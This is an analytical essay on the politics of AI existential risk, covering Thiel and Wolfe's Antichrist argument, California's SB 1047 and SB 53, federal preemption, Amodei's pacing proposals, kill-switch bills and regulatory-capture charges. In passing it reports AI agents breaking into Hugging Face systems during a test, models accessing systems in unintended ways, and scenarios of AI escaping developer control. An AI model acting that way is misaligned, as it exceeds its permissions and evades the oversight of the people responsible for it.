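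In the final pages, Thiel and Wolfe argue that people who ask "One world or none?" will choose one world, because the alternative is death. If the question is instead "Antichrist or Armageddon?", people can see that both answers are terrible and look for a third. Thiel and Wolfe answer "Neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies. This is a good correction to anyone who thinks those are the only two choices, but they don't say what the third way is.

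*The Pope and the Antichrist* says less about technology. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and mostly kept quiet about it. Benedict did refer to the Antichrist after his resignation. In 2015 he wrote to a Slovak politician that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding", and in a 2018 interview he warned of an "anti-Christian creed" in modern society. The evidence that he suspected a particular person is much weaker. Thiel and Wolfe think he suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through an ethic shared by all religions. They rely on hints, such as Benedict's joke that Solovyov's Antichrist has a doctorate from Tübingen, where Benedict and Küng had both taught.

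Benedict is also an awkward ally for an opponent of global governance. In his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, which Thiel and Wolfe don't discuss, he wrote of an urgent need for a "true world political authority" to deal with disarmament, the economy and the environment. He wanted it to be limited by law and to leave decisions to the smallest body that could handle them. In the second Hoover Institution interview, Thiel had already answered a similar proposal from the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, saying that power over something like nuclear weapons would have to sit at the top even under that principle. That is a serious objection, but Benedict, who knew the story of the Antichrist as well as Thiel does, did not conclude that every world authority must belong to the Antichrist.

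### The lectures and Pope Leo

Thiel gave his four closed lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated the series in Rome in March 2026. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* reports that he presented the San Francisco lectures as "political theology". Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article on the whole campaign, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel calls Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky legionnaires of the Antichrist, who unknowingly help the Antichrist by demanding worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums. According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel thinks Thunberg herself may well be the Antichrist. This is a very different claim, because an unwitting helper need not have evil intentions.

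Lichtenberg also cites unnamed "recent reporting" that Thiel now sees Pope Leo XIV as another unwitting helper because Leo is open to AI regulation. Thiel may have criticised Leo in a closed lecture, but neither essay mentions him. Thiel and Wolfe raise the possibility that Benedict suspected his successor, Francis, but they reject it in favour of Küng. Lichtenberg also finds a regulator in the second essay, but that essay never discusses regulation and mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

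Pope Leo XIV takes a different view of AI from Thiel's. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and work. That July the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, sent a UN summit on AI a message in Leo's name that encouraged coordinated local and global governance, which does not require a world state.

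Some Christian critics think Thiel has misused the Bible. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes Antonio Spadaro, an Italian Jesuit, as saying that Thiel in practice treats any attempt to regulate AI as "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist" and makes the Gospel a tool of geopolitical analysis. Thiel does tend that way, but "any attempt" goes further than his published words. The Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow criticises a different part of the argument in *Corrupting the Katechon*, where he accuses modern writers of assuming that they can always move on from St Paul and that doing so is progress. The Christian site Seen & Unseen cites C. S. Lewis's advice not to exaggerate the novelty of the atomic age, and objects that Thiel sounds as if he thinks people like him must save the world.

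Thiel also has Christian defenders. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* accepts his central warning that people afraid of the risks of freedom will give it up for safety.

### What survives without the theology

Thiel himself gave a secular version of his argument in the first Hoover Institution interview. He proposed adding a totalitarian world government to the usual list of existential risks, because nobody could reverse it and because the implied remedy for the other risks is a state strong enough to stop dangerous technology. This is a short form of the lock-in argument, and its strength depends on the same uncertain estimates.

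| Claim | Does it need theology? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can now destroy civilisation | No | Strong for nuclear weapons, disputed for AI |
| Fear can lead people to accept a world state | No | World government was a popular cause in the 1940s, but nobody created one |
| Nobody could reverse a world tyranny | No | No precedent, though such a state would have no outside rivals |
| The world state comes before the catastrophe | Yes | A reading of biblical prophecy |
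| Safety campaigners are helping the Antichrist | Yes | None apart from the prophecy |

Another reason Thiel gives for fearing the world state most is that nobody else does. In the second Hoover Institution interview, he inferred this because people talk freely about Armageddon but find talk of the Antichrist bizarre. People may find the word bizarre and still worry about a world state. Caplan, Bostrom and Ord had all written about permanent tyranny by 2020. Even if nobody had written about it, neglect would be a reason to study the danger, but would not show that it is large.

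The theological version is also very hard to refute. Thiel and Wolfe write that most Christians in the past would have taken silence about the Antichrist as a sign of his approach. People have started to discuss him since Thiel's lectures, but nothing in the argument implies that he is therefore further away.

### Could Thiel accept a safety rule?

Thiel comes closest to offering a test for international rules when he discusses trade. He rejects both ending globalisation and trusting it blindly. He told the Hoover Institution that countries may need trade treaties, but that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate them, because they will fight over the details. The same approach would allow an AI treaty if its negotiators feared a world state. They would probably insist on a narrow limit, an end date, a right to leave and an inspection body with no army.

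By that test, an agreement between the United States and China to limit large training runs could be acceptable, since the two rivals would still watch each other. A national law requiring laboratories to report accidents would be even easier to accept, because other countries could choose differently. A permanent global limit on compute would probably fail the test, since Thiel said on *Conversations with Tyler* that such control sounded at least as frightening as AI. He dislikes many national rules too, and jokes that if officials regulated video games as the FDA regulates drugs, people would still be playing *Pong*. That is an ordinary libertarian complaint about cost and delay, and it doesn't depend on his argument about the Antichrist.

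The religious version has no equivalent test. Thiel's Antichrist appears as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, perhaps even more Christian than Christ, so a rule's good purpose and careful limits could always be part of the deception. Lichtenberg objects that this makes it impossible to discuss AI regulation in good faith. The same suspicion could apply to Thiel, who also warns of a terrible danger and asks people to change their politics because of it. In the two Hoover interviews and the two essays, he names no AI safety rule that he would support.

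## How do both sides use existential risk in lawmaking?

Since 2024, supporters of AI safety bills have warned American legislators that AI could help terrorists or escape human control. Opponents have sometimes called those dangers imaginary. At other times they have warned of something worse, such as Chinese domination, and said that the bills would make it more likely.

### California's SB 1047

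State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. The bill covered models whose training took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It also covered altered versions of these models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

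SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk that their models would cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone else to cause one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable damage from crimes that an AI committed with little human supervision. These harms can fall far below an existential catastrophe, since the damage from a large hurricane can be a hundred times the $500 million threshold. A legislator could therefore vote for the bill without believing that AI might kill everyone.

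Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish a version of it, guard the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. For the smallest covered model, that meant about $10 million and $30 million.

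In August 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. They warned of severe risks from the next generation of AI and considered the bill remarkably light regulation for risks of that scale. After Wiener accepted several changes requested by Anthropic, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

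The main opponents objected to the bill without claiming that AI was harmless. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement on extinction, wrote that the federal government should make the rules about dangers to national security. It also expected the bill to slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped create modern image recognition, feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

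Li had a point. The shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, but the duty of care did cover many altered versions, so a cautious company might have decided not to publish its model at all. OpenAI's position was compatible with taking extinction seriously, but Congress was not close to passing such a law in 2024, so waiting for one meant having no binding rule for some time.

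Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the simplest uses of a large model, whether or not it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said California did not have to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

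If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a wider law, but that would have burdened the start-ups and universities that opponents wanted to protect. Newsom also complained that the bill covered simple uses, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. Wiener aimed the bill at the model rather than at its uses for that reason.

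Newsom asked Li and other academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had criticised but imposes lighter duties. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the law drops the vetoed bill's requirements for outside audits and shutdown capability, as well as its broad duty of care. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law counts an AI that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, a scenario that sceptics had dismissed as science fiction.

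Requiring a company to publish a plan may not reveal much about what it does. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants far stricter rules, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety document for SB 53 and kept a separate one as its own policy.

### Washington against the states

Many opponents of state AI rules turned to preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that American companies could not outpace China while obeying 50 sets of rules. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

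Amodei, writing in the New York Times, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was advancing so fast. The moratorium was defeated over concerns other than extinction. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, largely because it threatened laws on deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. She first negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support and moved to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025.

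After Congress declined again that autumn, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It described the United States as in a "race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by automated systems, not extinction. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the lawsuits would have to succeed, and a permanent national rule would still need Congress.

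States kept passing AI laws. Texas had passed one in June 2025 that forbids, among other things, AI designed to encourage suicide. In December, days after Trump's order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

By 2026, proposals to preempt state AI rules offered something in return. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when the White House issued another executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted state rules for three years.

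In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and risk assessments scaled to a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but no bill text, for a revised version that would preempt weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place.

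This shifted the dispute to whether a federal law should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules but would reject a ceiling. Amodei also wants a floor. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state rules on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes, but not on frontier safety.

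Existential risk gives some support to both sides. An AI that escaped from a laboratory in one state would not stay there, so a national rule makes sense, and 50 different approval procedures could delay a model everywhere. But a federal ceiling on state rules, fixed for years, would fit badly with a technology that changes within months, and states could not adopt stricter rules if Congress had set the ceiling too low. Supporters of a ceiling also have to show that existing state laws are slowing American companies in the race they describe. California and New York require documents and reports, but neither requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

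### The argument over pace

In the summer of 2026 the debate moved from paperwork to the speed of AI development. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, and he linked this goal to a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about that summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

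Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit unchecked progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to coordinate their output. Amodei did not support the pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023, when models were much weaker.

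Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, but Trump did not. On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. The same day he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Scribner counted it as his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

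On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats. It also promises to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents had done in July. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of independent board members oversees the work.

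The Accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and wanted the companies to police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. It also contains no limit on speed, which was the main point of Amodei's essay. Yet its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, signed a text that treats future regulation as reasonable.

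Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a federal law. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI promises great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* details the proposals, which would apply only to frontier companies.

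- Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, as banks admit supervisors.
- A much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
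- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei leaves the levels to a qualified agency.

The waiting period is the most original idea. Even if an AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic's own voluntary wait of 14 days would allow 26. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI can build better AI almost without people, which is the situation Amodei considers most dangerous. It has much less effect while human work and computing time are the main limits, because other preparations can go on during the wait. But a company could try to avoid the rule by dividing one large advance into several small ones, none of which makes the new model "much more capable".

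Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

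Mowshowitz, who fears the same catastrophe as Amodei, doubts that much of this would work. He expects that a determined company could write a reassuring risk report whatever it was doing. He also says that laboratories that promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. His larger complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful companies can build AI safely. If Mowshowitz is right, the rules could delay a disaster without preventing it, and the case for an indefinite halt would be stronger than Amodei allows.

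### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu said the bill was meant to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. If an incident occurred, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

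According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal would cover only operators whose system cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

Taken literally, these conditions leave large gaps. A new model has earned nothing in the previous year, even though it might be the most capable in the world. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in started in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced would apparently not have covered it. Legislators could close both gaps by replacing the revenue condition and including accidents during tests.

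Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch that the companies would control. On 16 September he asked the Senate to approve his AI Emergency Button Act without a full debate, which any one senator can prevent. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered a study committee, and Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. The high thresholds in Lieu's bill largely address Paul's prescription example.

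There are also practical objections to an AI kill switch. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so officials would have to find all of it before they could switch it off. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt the many businesses that depend on a model. Wilson's objection is weaker for a frontier model that runs only in its developer's data centres, and Barlet's is a reason to define an emergency narrowly.

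| Measure | Whom it covers | What officials could do | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Sue for 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeated violations | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Fine up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
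| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with duties that depend on revenue and resources | Suspend development in an "imminent catastrophic risk" | House bill, with changes under discussion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems above $100 million in training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. Lieu hoped to pass his own bill before the end of the year. Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

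### China, tyranny and delayed cures

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accepts that superintelligence might escape control but says that companies exaggerate the evidence. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying, "China's gonna win if we do this." In IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, the television commentator Bill O'Reilly says that Trump similarly believes China would use AI as a weapon and "dominate the world".

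A forecast that China will win is no easier to verify than a forecast of extinction. Sacks asks Anthropic for evidence that the danger is as large as it says, but he doesn't estimate how much a testing queue would slow American companies or what China would gain. A delay of a few weeks would not support his conclusion, and if he expects years, he needs to explain why the agency would be that slow. He does compare the agency to those that approve drugs and aircraft, which is at least a reason to put a deadline on any test.

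Supporters of safety rules cite the same danger. Anthropic says that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and Amodei combines his speed limit with tighter chip export controls and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, in his latest essay, he says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He and Sacks therefore agree that an American lead matters, but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. Whether giving up some of the lead raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the race argument is right.

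Opponents also apply the fear of an uncontrollable power to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded the AI video company Argil, replied to Amodei's November essay that the officials with a kill switch would be the plan's weak point. He complained that Amodei had written pages on how to align AI and nothing on how to align those officials. His complaint applies even more directly to Lieu's bill, which names the department that would order a shutdown. Anyone who shares his worry could ask for a court to review each order, and for the order to expire unless officials renewed it. But the worry also applies to Trump's alternative, because a president who claims to be the only guardrail AI needs is asking for more personal trust than a law with auditors and published reports would require.

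The appeal to medicine is the most emotionally powerful argument against regulation. Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". Amodei finds the appeal powerful too. In his September essay he recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

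About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and slowing frontier development by a year would delay every cure by a year, the delay would cause about 30 million deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a rough calculation shows that the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. For a 90-day delay, the threshold is about 0.09 points.

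These assumptions favour Andreessen, because researchers could keep using existing models during a slowdown and many cures would depend on slow clinical trials. On these numbers, someone who thinks the total danger is 0.1% should still oppose a one-year delay, but someone who accepts the 10% estimate should support it if the extra year removes a twentieth of the danger. The calculation also counts every death equally. Counting years of life instead would make a delay easier to justify, because many of the people AI might save are old, while extinction would also kill children. Andreessen is right that delay has victims, but he does not compare them with the people a delay might save.

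### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047 was similar to one that AI ethics researchers had made since 2023. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter demanding a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied that it focused on imaginary future machines and neglected what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the spread of synthetic media. That June, Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics often want more regulation of AI, but opponents of safety bills can use the same complaint to argue that a legislature is working on the wrong problem.

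Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about different risks.

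The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which stayed high. If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, that concern should have fallen. Participants in general worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about one danger leaves less for another. They are weaker evidence about politics, because the participants answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics fear the effect of years of coverage. A person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has limited space. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, editors or research funders.

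The long fight over catastrophic risk did not stop California from acting on present harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several against deepfakes. The EU's AI Act covers both job screening and systemic risk. A legislature could still neglect one danger for the other, particularly with only days left in its session, as the House had in September 2026. But the clearest attempt to remove protection against present harms came from supporters of preemption, who appealed to the race with China. Their ten-year moratorium, which senators deleted in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing rules against both algorithmic discrimination and catastrophe.

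## Do AI safety rules protect the leading companies?

Many opponents of AI rules distrust the executives who ask for them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI already sold such a model, and a licensing requirement could keep out companies that didn't yet have one. In their view, warnings of extinction help the leading companies persuade governments to shut out competitors.

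Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a wider definition by Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Under this definition, a company captures policy when it weakens or stops a law, as well as when it uses one to exclude rivals.

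AI regulators are easy to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who don't understand a model have to ask the people who built it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and that AI companies are not the only groups that could capture a regulator. Lawyers, universities, hospitals and media companies could all lose income to AI, and they could press a regulator to protect that income.

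### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in American politics, using the example of places that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained from them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans, and the two groups did not have to meet.

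Andreessen (2023) applied the pattern to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI will destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms aimed at the largest banks left those banks even larger. He also thought that people paid to raise the alarm about AI were probably bootleggers.

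Yandle's pattern explains why a law passes, but not whether it is a good one. Alcohol may do as much harm as the Baptists think, even if bootleggers profit from the ban. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to Andreessen from the venture capital firm Point Nine, complains that he psychoanalyses worried people instead of answering them. It says his only argument about the danger itself is that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. Andreessen also invests in AI start-ups, so by his own test he would be a bootlegger on the side opposing regulation.

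### The charge since 2023

Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research team, made a similar accusation in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a small number of companies would control AI. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so strict rules on open models would have hurt it more than the companies he accused.

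Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. That is a good answer to the suspicion of self-interest, and academics with no AI company to protect can give a similar one, but it does not clear the chief executives of AI companies.

In May 2025, David Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that there was an "agenda" behind Anthropic's sensational warnings. That October, while still at the White House, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker recalls. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The exemption is in California's SB 53, so that part of his answer is easy to check. His point about start-ups is weaker, because a company can want them as customers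 but not as competitors.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly on frontier AI and need nobody's permission to slow down. He thinks they already have commercial reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) explains that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline AI companies.

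Sacks is right that a company can hold back its own model, but in a duopoly, a company that slows down alone loses customers to the other, which is a reason for a rule that binds both. Sacks also accused the two companies of wanting an approval process that would replace liability. But under Amodei's later proposal, companies could still be sued even if they followed every safety rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report.

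The accusation that safety rules protect the leading companies spread after Amodei outlined a federal law on 30 November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Hot Air (2026), a conservative opinion site, described it as a fence around the big American companies that would also keep out foreign models. In September, Hunter (2026) had written in the Australian journal On Line Opinion that large companies ask for rules that "freeze the market in their favor". Both point out that Chinese models are much cheaper, by up to 30 times according to Hot Air and 100 times according to Hunter. Neither has evidence of Amodei's intentions except that he might benefit.

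Some people who want strict AI rules also suspect that safety rules could protect the leading companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for opposing regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts complain Amodei's plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

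### How a rule can shut out competitors

Many compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. Suppose a law requires legal advice, safety documents and an outside audit that together cost $2 million a year. That would take 20% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.2% of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. The small developer might have to dismiss a fifth of its researchers. These figures are hypothetical, but the EU's estimates for its AI Act show the same pattern.

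A licence also takes time to get. If approval takes six months, a developer that spends $10 million a year will spend $5 million before it can sell anything, while an established company can support itself with income from its existing products.

The same effect has appeared under the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of them for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop the small ones. Concentration in that market rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR, so a law can help large companies even if they opposed it.

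Rules can also exclude open models without mentioning them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off. A developer that publishes a model can't do either once other people have copied it. A duty to monitor every user or shut down every copy would therefore effectively ban open release. This would help closed companies, so Ng and LeCun had reason to worry about such duties. But a legislator might still have a sound reason for the rule, because nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

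The choice of auditors could give leading companies another advantage. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build such models. Sacks says that METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. If auditors share one company's methods and ideas about safety, its competitors may have to adopt them.

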